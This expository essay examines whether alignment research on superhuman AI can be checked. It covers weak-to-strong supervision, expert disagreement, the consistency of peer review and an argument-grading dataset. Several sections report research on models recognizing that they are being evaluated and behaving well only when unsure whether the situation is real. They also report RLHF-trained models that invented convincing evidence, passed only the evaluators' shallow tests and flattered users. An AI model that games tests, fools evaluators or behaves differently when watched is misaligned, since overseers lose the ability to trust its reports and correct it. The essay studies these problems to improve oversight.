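Researchers could test part of the first premise directly. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models, to see whether the results resemble those from using small models as supervisors. Adults know the correct answers to the children's questions, so researchers could still check the models' answers.

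### Does the effect survive greater capability?

Burns and colleagues varied the size of both models so they could plot a trend. As the student grew, PGR rose on the text tasks but fell on chess puzzles. Extending the text trend to superhuman students suggests good results, while extending the chess trend suggests almost none. Choosing between them requires judging whether supervising a superhuman model is more like classifying text or playing chess, and more data points on either trend wouldn't settle that.

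In theory, the effect should fade. A student trained only to match its supervisor's labels should, with unlimited labels, end up matching them perfectly, which gives a PGR of zero. The 2025 post argues that something similar must happen once the student is strong enough compared with its supervisor. But within the range that Burns and colleagues tested, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

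Both could be right if the trend reverses once the student is much stronger than its teacher. The post compares the student to an emulator, a program that lets a modern computer run games written for an old console. Imitating the console exactly takes far more computing power than the console had. Similarly, a student might have to be enormously stronger than its teacher to copy every mistake, and nobody knows how much stronger.

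Burns and colleagues assume that people would use the effect to align only a moderately superhuman model, which could then help align its successors, so the effect doesn't have to persist indefinitely as models improve. They suggest that the gap between the human supervisors and that first model might be at most a factor of 10,000 in effective computing power, well inside the range of their experiment. This is a reasonable way to shrink the problem, but nobody knows where to place a human supervisor on a scale that measures language models by computing power.

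Techniques can also fail to carry over even when the underlying effect does. When Wen and colleagues moved one of their agents' best techniques from small models to a production model, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that a better set-up would have produced a larger improvement.

### Would the model know it was a test?

The students in the 2023 experiment had learned only to predict text. Burns and colleagues assumed that such models have no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive their trainers, but listed this as an assumption that might be false. That assumption is harder to defend for newer models trained to act as agents. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that awareness of being evaluated had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained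 with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed this awareness and rarer when they added it. If that holds generally, safety tests make models look safer than they are.

If models' ability to recognize tests grew predictably with size, developers could estimate how well the next model would recognize them. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported such a trend across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that the trend did not hold across 11 models from three families. In two of the families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the internal signal of test recognition did not rise steadily with size and was sometimes weaker in larger models.

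The 2025 study excluded Qwen models because their results looked anomalous, which was consistent with earlier reports that those models had seen benchmark questions in training. The 2026 study looked for such memorization and found no evidence that it explained the pattern. So a curve may depend on a judgement about which models to include, even if anyone can plot it.

The cues that models use to recognize a test may also change as models get larger. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), models with fewer than five billion parameters relied on formatting and artificial-looking input for over 90% of their reasoning about whether a prompt was a test. At around 12 billion parameters, that share dropped to about 60%, and the models drew more on remembered benchmarks and on reasoning about the situation. Test designers will find the situation harder to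 disguise than the formatting, which they can clean up fairly easily.

*The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post by Charlie Griffin and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a test of an untrusted model has to be safe, so its designers limit the harm the model could do. But a useful deployment has to give the model some real power. A capable enough model could tell the two apart by that difference alone, however realistic the documents and tools in the test look. It wouldn't have to tell them apart every time, because it could behave well whenever it was unsure.

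The same problem makes it hard to measure whether a model is aware of being tested. Researchers can build one scenario that looks like a test and another that looks like deployment, then see whether the model treats them differently. But both are tests, and a smart model could recognize them as such.

Griffin and his colleagues outline a partial answer in *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*. Skilled people stand in for the untrusted model and try to tell tests from real use. Their success sets an upper limit on how well a model of about expert human level could do the same. The method doesn't extend to superhuman models, which the researchers expect to recognize tests. It also can't easily rule out a model that waits to act until the rare case that is most obviously real. Griffin thinks 2026 models probably couldn't follow this strategy across many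 separate conversations, but says this is harder to show.

### No track record and no second try

Engineers can estimate how likely a new bridge is to fail from the records of similar bridges. Statisticians call such a set of comparable cases a *reference class*. AIs more capable than any human have no reference class. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but they can do little besides play chess. People can suggest substitutes, such as earlier AI models, children who grow up to outthink their parents, or people who gain great power. The answer depends on which substitute they use, and they can choose among the substitutes only by arguing about which similarities matter.

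Data can also be missing because developers can't yet create the conditions they want to test, even where it would be safe to do so. Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that developers may want to know how their AI would behave if it became much more intelligent, or if somebody had already cured cancer.

He calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". At some point, developers will give an AI options that would let it take control from people, and rely on it to reject those options. Before then, they can train and test it only in situations without such options. If it then takes one, nobody may be able to correct the mistake and try again.

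People can sometimes get something right the first time. Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example, and he is also confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. He worries more about AI because it is harder to understand and might be misleading its testers. Each later, more capable model would also have new dangerous options, so there would be several first tries. He considers success on one meaningful evidence that the next will succeed.

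Five generations passing safely in a row would be weak evidence that the next one will. If each had the same independent chance of failing, five successes would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 successes. A constant failure rate is also doubtful, because each generation would be more capable than the one before.

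A success may also take a long time to confirm. Griffin and colleagues note that a cautious AI could wait for signs that it has been in use for a while before misbehaving, so good behaviour in the first weeks would prove little. Forecasts of distant events also take a long time to check.

### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

Sometimes the only direct way to check an answer is to act on it, which could be catastrophic if the answer is wrong. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note written for colleagues, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". It distinguishes how direct feedback is from how safe it is to obtain. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but if it fails, a patient may die. Testing the drug on cells in a petri dish is safe, but the cells may respond differently from a patient.

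Making AI more productive offers a fairly smooth path between these extremes. A developer could train a model to increase the value of a virtual trading wallet, then a real one, and finally a whole company, by any legal means. The financial and legal risks grow with each step, but an irresponsible company could take even the last step several times and learn from the results. This kind of feedback can also check work on fuzzy tasks. A document about company culture is difficult to grade, but a good one should eventually help profits, just as a good idea for improving models eventually raises benchmark scores. Griffin argues that collecting the feedback isn't what makes this work dangerous, though the work could still produce a dangerous model.

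Alignment research may have no such path. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the model. The safe kinds of feedback are much less direct. For example, developers could ask human evaluators whether a piece of research looks good, but Griffin doubts that optimizing for their approval would be wise.

The same problem would arise if people used weak-to-strong training on an actual superhuman model. Suppose they use their own flawed labels to train it to recognize dangerous code, and it approves a program that nobody understands. They could run the program to find out whether the model was right, but if it was wrong, they would find out too late to prevent the harm.

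In most sciences, later results expose this kind of error. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this history to show how repeated testing makes up for poor individual judgement. Physicists wasted time and effort on the mistaken belief, but an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

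### What experiments can still settle

Griffin thinks much depends on two disagreements, one about how much researchers have learned from work on current models that will still hold for superhuman ones, and the other about whether capabilities will grow smoothly or in jumps. One reader of his note replied that progress so far has been fast but very continuous, and that more frequent releases have made the gaps between models smaller.

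If that continues, researchers can test much of the second premise experimentally. They could repeat the weak-to-strong experiment with every new generation, using an older model as the supervisor, and they would probably see a fading effect decline before it disappeared. Carlsmith likewise argues that each generation only has to behave well itself and help with the next one, which is a much smaller leap than a single AI staying safe all the way from human level to vastly beyond it.

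Researchers can also test whether a method transfers by developing it in one setting and trying it in another that they had set aside. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* (2026) describes one such test, in which AI agents found a method for reducing deception on a small model, and the method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which studies supervision on unfamiliar data, the student model learned from several weak supervisors at once and usually came to rely most on the best one, without information about which one that was.

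Such tests are useful partly because they can show that a skill doesn't carry over to harder problems. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, then tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had practised on, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse. On text questions, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the harder ones. Researchers can therefore partly determine how far a skill extends by measuring it on each task.

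In an example from Carlsmith, a test of this kind would be quite convincing. An AI must not press a button that would give it more computing power, and its developers have never been able to test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of several other teams out of training, then check whether the AI ignores the button the first time it meets each group. If it does, and it isn't hiding its intentions, there is little reason to think Dolphins fans will be different.

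The move from safe to dangerous situations is harder to test in advance because every test has to be safe. Developers can study how an AI responds to a little more power or a new tool, but an AI that could take control may face pressures that no safe test includes. Carlsmith suspects that some "stepping into the unknown" will always remain, especially when the AI gains new abilities at the same time. He adds that this would also be true of a trusted person given the power to take over the world, so the difficulty isn't entirely specific to AI.

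Better tools for looking inside models could shrink this remainder. So could a way to make a model sincerely believe that a fake opportunity was real, though Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on having one. Without either, researchers who have seen an effect hold for several generations of models must still judge whether the next model differs in a way that would break it. Two of them could look at the same plots and disagree, and no result would show who was right until somebody deployed the model.

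## Do experts agree enough to serve as the answer key?

When no program can check an answer, the obvious substitute is an expert. A panel of experts could serve as the answer key for questions about AI risk if its grades were usually right, a different panel would give much the same grades, and the experts could produce enough grades to be useful.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Of the eleven sceptics, nine were superforecasters, who have exceptional records on shorter-term forecasts, and two were experts in the field. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

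In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize that person's views.

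| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said this was because of policy responses to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to react.

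These estimates would be hard to turn into an answer key. If a model answered 5%, the sceptics would call that far too high and most of the concerned group would probably call it too low. Averaging doesn't produce a single answer either, because the mean of the 22 final estimates is about 12% and the median is about 2.2%. The median falls in the narrow gap between the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group. A different mix of participants would change both figures.

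The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the project doesn't show how far apart experts typically are. It is better evidence about whether long, well-run discussion brings people who disagree closer together, and in this case the discussion barely did. An earlier forecasting tournament found a similar split between AI experts and superforecasters, who didn't persuade each other much either.

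Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of it. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

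Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

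The groups also had different worldviews. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Sceptics doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for predicting the future, and the concerned group gave them more weight. This is a problem for using experts to grade reasoning about AI risk, because much of that reasoning consists of such arguments.

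Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to produce somewhat more movement. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a new study together, whereas the participants in the AI project could not run a study that would show what happens by 2100.

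### Two committees, one paper

Experts might agree more about the quality of research than about the future. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how much its reviewers agree. In 2021 its organizers assigned a random 10% of submissions to two committees each, dividing the reviewers between them at random. Neither committee knew that the other existed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results with those of a smaller experiment from 2014.

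| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, but most of their agreement was about papers that neither accepted. In 2021, both committees accepted 99 papers, and only one committee accepted another 203. If the conference had repeated its review with new reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The committees agreed even less about the best work. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

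Many of the disputed papers were close calls. When the organizers asked the senior reviewers about them, 48% of the answers said the paper could have gone either way. If those papers count as agreements, the disagreement rate drops to 16%. But in 45% of the answers the reviewers stood by the original decision, and in only 7% did they concede that the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

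More recent evidence looks similar. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used published scores to simulate second committees for ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and estimated that they would have disagreed with the first on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat underestimated the real disagreement. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one set of reviews scored one paper above another, an independent set put them in the same order only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

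Scores can also mean different things to different groups of reviewers. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) examined 50,289 ICLR papers and found that the chance of acceptance at a given average score varied by research area. Some scores don't reflect the reviewer's opinion. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes NeurIPS reviewers who raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

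Peer review is an imperfect comparison because reviewers judge whether a paper is new and important as well as whether it is sound, and they can reasonably differ about importance. A narrower question with a detailed rubric might produce more agreement. But machine learning papers contain proofs and experiments that reviewers can check, which should make them easier to grade than an argument about AIs that don't exist yet.

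### Random error and shared bias

Disagreement is less of a problem if the experts' errors are random, because averaging reduces random errors. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, model each score from the 2014 conference, which they chaired, as a sum:

*yᵢⱼ = fᵢ + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ*

Here *yᵢⱼ* is the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i*, *fᵢ* is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, *bⱼ* is how generous reviewer *j* is in general, and *εᵢⱼ* is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The estimated variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Apart from differences in generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from reviewers' personal opinions. Averaging the scores of *n* independent reviewers shrinks the variance of that personal part to 1.27/*n*.

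Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part "objective quality", but it also contains any mistake that all the reviewers make. Averaging can't remove that. If every rater's error combines a shared bias *B* with an independent error of typical size *s*, the expected squared error of the average is:

*B² + s²/n*

Suppose a critique deserves a strength score of 0.30. Each expert's individual error is typically 0.20, and all of them also lean 0.15 too high because the critique is confidently written. A single rating will typically be off by 0.25, the average of four by 0.18, and the average of a hundred by just over 0.15. Two panels of a hundred would usually give scores within a few hundredths of each other, so the scores would look extremely reliable even though both were too high by about half the correct score.

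Cortes and Lawrence write, "Consistency does not imply correctness." For example, two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can be more consistent than human ones, but this doesn't show that their decisions are more correct.

Reviewers' judgments of papers can at least be compared with what happened later. Seven years after the 2014 conference, the scores of accepted papers had essentially no correlation with their citation counts (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations. The reviewers therefore seem to have been better at recognizing weak papers than at identifying the most influential ones. Citations measure attention more than truth, but an argument about superhuman AI may not get even that limited a test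 before someone has to act on it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats human error in training as a research problem of its own. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda suggests pooling raters, giving more weight to confident ones, and letting them talk before they rate. Pooling works only if the raters' errors are independent, and weighting by confidence helps only if the confident raters are more accurate. Discussion is more promising when most raters share a mistake, because one who has spotted it can explain it to the others, whereas her rating alone would barely change the average. But the eight weeks of debate about AI risk suggest that an explanation may not be enough.

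### What happens when models train on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings, train a *reward model* to predict them, and then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. The main model can therefore learn to exploit any bias the raters share.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small models that are now old. They chose two tasks with known answers, so they could compare what people approved of with what was correct. People had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text in one task, and ten minutes to decide whether a program worked in the other. Their pay depended on judging correctly.

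RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. People also became worse at spotting wrong answers:

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
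| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Although nobody had told the models to mislead, they learned to invent more convincing evidence when answering questions and to defend wrong answers without contradicting themselves. Their programs became harder to read and often passed the evaluators' few tests but failed the full test suite. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correct answers instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

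The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, and the study didn't compare evaluators with different levels of expertise. The programming reward only imitated human checking. But a developer who saw only the approval rates would have concluded that the models were getting better. The researchers knew otherwise because they had an answer key, which conceptual questions lack.

Later research clarified when this happens. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study models' tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that optimization makes an unwanted behaviour more common if it is overrepresented among high-reward responses. To see how often that condition holds, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models.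 On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set then increased agreement with the error on those questions and reduced it on the others. Training on human feedback can therefore also make a model more truthful, if the raters reward corrections.

Shapira and colleagues contrast this with verifiable rewards. If a test suite rewards a wrong program, the tests are badly specified and someone can fix them, whereas a reward model that favours flattery may accurately reflect what people prefer. The problem has also appeared in products. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model responded approvingly to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

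People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they seem to need the correct answers to do it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, so a record of bad advice did not protect them. Many participants were undergraduates answering questions chosen to be difficult, and experts might be more resistant, but an expert who relies on an AI's arguments about AI risk also lacks that feedback.

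### The price of a million ratings

A training run that goes through a thousand conceptual questions 125 times, with eight attempts at each question per pass, produces a million attempts to grade. At ten minutes per rating, the grading takes about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. A hundred experts doing nothing else could finish in ten months, or in two and a half years if three experts rated each attempt to reduce random error.

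A test suite with a three-second limit would take at most 833 hours of computer time for the same number of attempts, or 50 minutes on a thousand processors. For large software projects, where scoring one attempt takes 41 to 180 seconds, a thousand machines would need 11 to 50 hours.

Finding qualified people is a bigger obstacle than money. Wen and colleagues paid at most $9 for each judgement of a program, and at that rate a million judgements would cost at most $9 million, which a large AI company can afford. But NeurIPS needed 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 papers in 2025, and its organizers said that recruiting on that scale brought in less experienced people. Few people know the arguments about AI risk well enough to grade them, and grading takes time away from their research.

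Developers can train a reward model on a small number of ratings to generate more, but the model will also learn the raters' shared biases. They could instead have an AI do the rating and experts check its work. *EduPanel* (2026) tried this with ratings of teaching videos, and the experts caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted.

### Agreeing about an argument

People who disagree about a conclusion may still agree about whether an argument for it is good, so grading arguments, as Cooper and colleagues do, could work even when experts disagree about AI risk. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a researcher who puts it at 25% could both see that a particular objection misreads the argument it responds to.

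The adversarial collaboration offers some support for this, because each side understood the other's reasoning. But people can understand an argument without agreeing on its strength, and the two groups differed on how far to trust long theoretical arguments. Experts are more likely to agree on small, specific questions, such as whether a critic has addressed the claim the author made. Several experts rated some of the same critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which makes it possible to measure how much they agree.

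## Can arguments be graded when conclusions cannot?

Cooper and colleagues call their dataset of graded arguments LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. It has two main versions. They describe the earlier one in a paper dated September 2025 and posted as a preprint in July 2026. The later one, released in August 2026, is larger.

### Why an argument might be easier to judge

Cooper and colleagues expect arguments to be easier to grade than conclusions, and they think it helps if the rater knows which claims and considerations have already been raised. Narrow questions can also help, because a single grade would hide some differences between arguments. In their utilitarianism example, the objection about moral intuitions is more central, but the one about infinite amounts of well-being is harder to dispute.

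They concede that these claims are hard to justify in theory. As evidence, they note that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This support is weaker than it seems, because people may agree on which arguments matter but disagree on which succeed, and LMCA's raters have to judge both. For example, two philosophers can agree that every ethics course should include the trolley problem, which asks whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five, and still disagree about how much it damages utilitarianism.

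Researchers had collected graded arguments before. IBM's Project Debater produced several datasets around 2020, but the arguments were only one or two sentences long, and online workers gave each a single score. DebateBench contains speeches from debating competitions with the judges' marks. Some questions on the American law school admission test ask which fact would refute a text, which is close to asking what is central to it. Other studies measured how well arguments persuade non-experts, but persuasiveness is a poor substitute for quality because training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

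### Where the arguments come from

For the 2025 version, Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Others came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, existing datasets, language models and the team itself. The topics include AI safety, decision theory (the study of rational choice), ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Only a small minority of the early items covered AI safety or decision theory, the areas the team cares about most.

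Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To choose these, the team generated a large number, had its best AI judges rate them all, and picked out critiques on which the judges disagreed, along with some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. It made the final selection by hand. This process makes the dataset harder, so a model's error rate on LMCA doesn't show how often the model would misjudge an ordinary objection.

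Raters don't see who or what wrote a critique, although they could in some early cases. They first rate each critique separately. If their scores are far apart, they discuss it, and a rater who has overlooked something can add a new rating with the reason for the change. The original rating stays on record.

Emery Cooper, the main rater, also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest AI judges. This probably corrected some slips, but it could also make the AI judges look slightly better than they are. A mistake that Cooper shared with the judges would cause no disagreement, so the recheck would not catch it.

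| | Paper (September 2025) | Release (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positions** | 442 | 560 |
| **Critiques** | 951 | 1,461 |
| **Ratings** | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| **Critiques that Cooper rated** | 946 | All but 16 |
| **How a model's score is calculated** | Two measures of error, where lower is better | Correlation with the experts' average, times 100, where higher is better |

The 1,458 ratings would have taken about 120 to 365 hours even if every text had been short enough to rate in 5 to 15 minutes. That is feasible for a test, but a large training run might need a million ratings.

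### Seven scores

The rubric asks for seven numbers between 0 and 1.

| Score | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| **Centrality** | How much would the position suffer if the disputed claims were false? |
| **Strength** | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| **Correctness** | What share of the critique is true? |
| **Clarity** | Can a reader who makes an effort pin down what it means? |
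| **Dead weight** | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument? |
| **Single issue** | Does it stick to one point? |
| **Overall** | How good is it, all things considered? |

The centrality of an objection can sometimes be calculated. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either. Z then has a 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% chance of being true. Disproving X alone lowers that to 50%, a reduction of one third, so an objection to X has a centrality of about 1/3. An objection to both X and Y has a centrality of 1, because the position has no support without them.

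Raters set the overall score by multiplying strength by centrality and then adjusting the result. Insight and good writing might raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation surrounded by vague and mistaken text might get only 0.5.

Other rules cover common points that only look like arguments. A critic who reports that most philosophers reject a view gets a strength of 0 unless she also gives a reason to reject it. A critic who objects that a policy could have downsides without naming any also gets a 0, because anyone proposing the policy would already know that. The rubric's term for such points is "priced in". If the position is that AI systems might deceive their trainers, a critic's claim that the *real* problem with AI is social bias is usually dead weight. But a critic who finds a loophole in a proposed technique for aligning AI should get a high score, even if the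 loophole is easy to close.

Raters often can't tell whether a critique is central but weak, or strong but beside the point. For example, a critic might argue that approval voting fails a criterion that the critic wrongly considers vital. One rater might take the target to be the voting rule as a whole and give high centrality and low strength. Another might take it to be the narrow claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and give low centrality and high strength. The product of the two scores should be the same in both cases, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they score models.

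### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One item concerns a view often traced to the philosopher David Hume, that nobody can derive a moral claim from purely factual ones. The position offers a counterexample, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

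On this view, both premises are factual, since one is that a person holds a certain belief and the other is that her beliefs are true. A critic replies that the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought".

This reply is wrong. Premise 1 reports a belief about what Bertie ought to do, and it can be true even if Bertie has no such duty. In the same way, you can report that a child believes in Santa Claus without believing in him yourself. Three experts gave the reply overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, which locates the moral claim in premise 2. Premise 2 is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. That includes her beliefs about what people ought to do, so anyone who accepts the premise has already accepted a moral claim.

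Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, mistakenly answered 0.9. Its written reasoning includes the point that defeats the critic, that premise 1 only describes a belief, but still ends with the conclusion that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models a few rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these mistakes but not all.

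The paper's *custom weighted loss* measures how far a model's ratings are from a person's. With Δ for the difference between the two ratings, it is:

*Loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|*

If the human rater scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, the loss instead counts only clarity and the overall score, half each, because the other ratings mean little when she can't tell what the critic is arguing. Here Cooper gave full marks for clarity, so the long formula applies:

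| | Cooper | Opus 4 | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| **Centrality × strength** | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| **Clarity** | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Correctness** | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| **Dead weight** | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Single issue** | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.73** |

The worst possible loss is 1. By the same formula, the other two experts' ratings of this critique differ from Cooper's by only 0.02 and 0.045. This was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes, and the model's average loss on the dataset was 0.242.

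The item is good because the error is clear once someone points it out. The near-perfect marks for the better critique are more debatable. The position explicitly presents premise 2 as factual, so by giving those marks the experts have taken a side on what counts as a moral claim.

### Scoring the order instead of the numbers

Mean squared error, the obvious way to score a model, rewards it for avoiding extreme ratings. Suppose the experts rated every critique either 0 or 1, and a model was right 80% of the time. If it answered 0 or 1, its mean squared error would be 0.20. If it answered 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error would fall to 0.8 × 0.17² + 0.2 × 0.83², or about 0.16, though its judgement would be no better. On the real data, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a program that gave every critique the average score of a little over 0.3.

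Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a measure that depends only on the order of the model's ratings, not their size. This *weighted pairwise ranking error* compares two critiques of the same position. The loss is zero if the model gives the higher rating to the critique that the human rater scored higher. If the model reverses the order, the loss is the gap between the two human scores, and if it rates the critiques equally, the loss is half that gap. The final figure averages the loss over the pairs for each position, and then over positions.

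Suppose Cooper gives two critiques 0.45 and 0.43. A model that reverses them loses 0.02, and one that rates them equally loses 0.01. The penalty is small because such a small gap could easily be noise. A model that reversed the two Aunt Dahlia critiques, which Cooper rated 1 and 0, would lose 1, fifty times as much. But the measure can't detect a judge that rates everything too highly. Opus 4 gave the bad Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9, and it would have lost nothing if it had given the good one 0.95.

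On 856 such pairs, GPT-5 had the lowest error of the 2025 models, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings get half the pairs wrong, so the average gap between the human scores must be about twice 0.173, or 0.35. A model that got every pair wrong would have an error of that size, and GPT-5's error was roughly 23% of it. OpenAI's o3-pro had an error of 0.083, a difference from GPT-5 well within the margin of error, while two small models did no better than random ratings.

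### How closely do the raters agree?

To find out how far the experts agreed, Cooper and colleagues had six people rate critiques from the same set of 52, which covered 19 positions. Four rated all 52, one rated 43 and one rated 23. They first rated without seeing each other's scores, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed.

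The table compares the raters with GPT-5, using the custom loss. The first three rows come from the wider dataset and use Cooper's first ratings as the answer key. The last two come from the 52 critiques and use the panel's average rating after the discussion.

| Who rated | Critiques | Human loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
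| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Panel, before discussion | 52 | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.169 |
| Panel, after discussion | 52 | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.169 |

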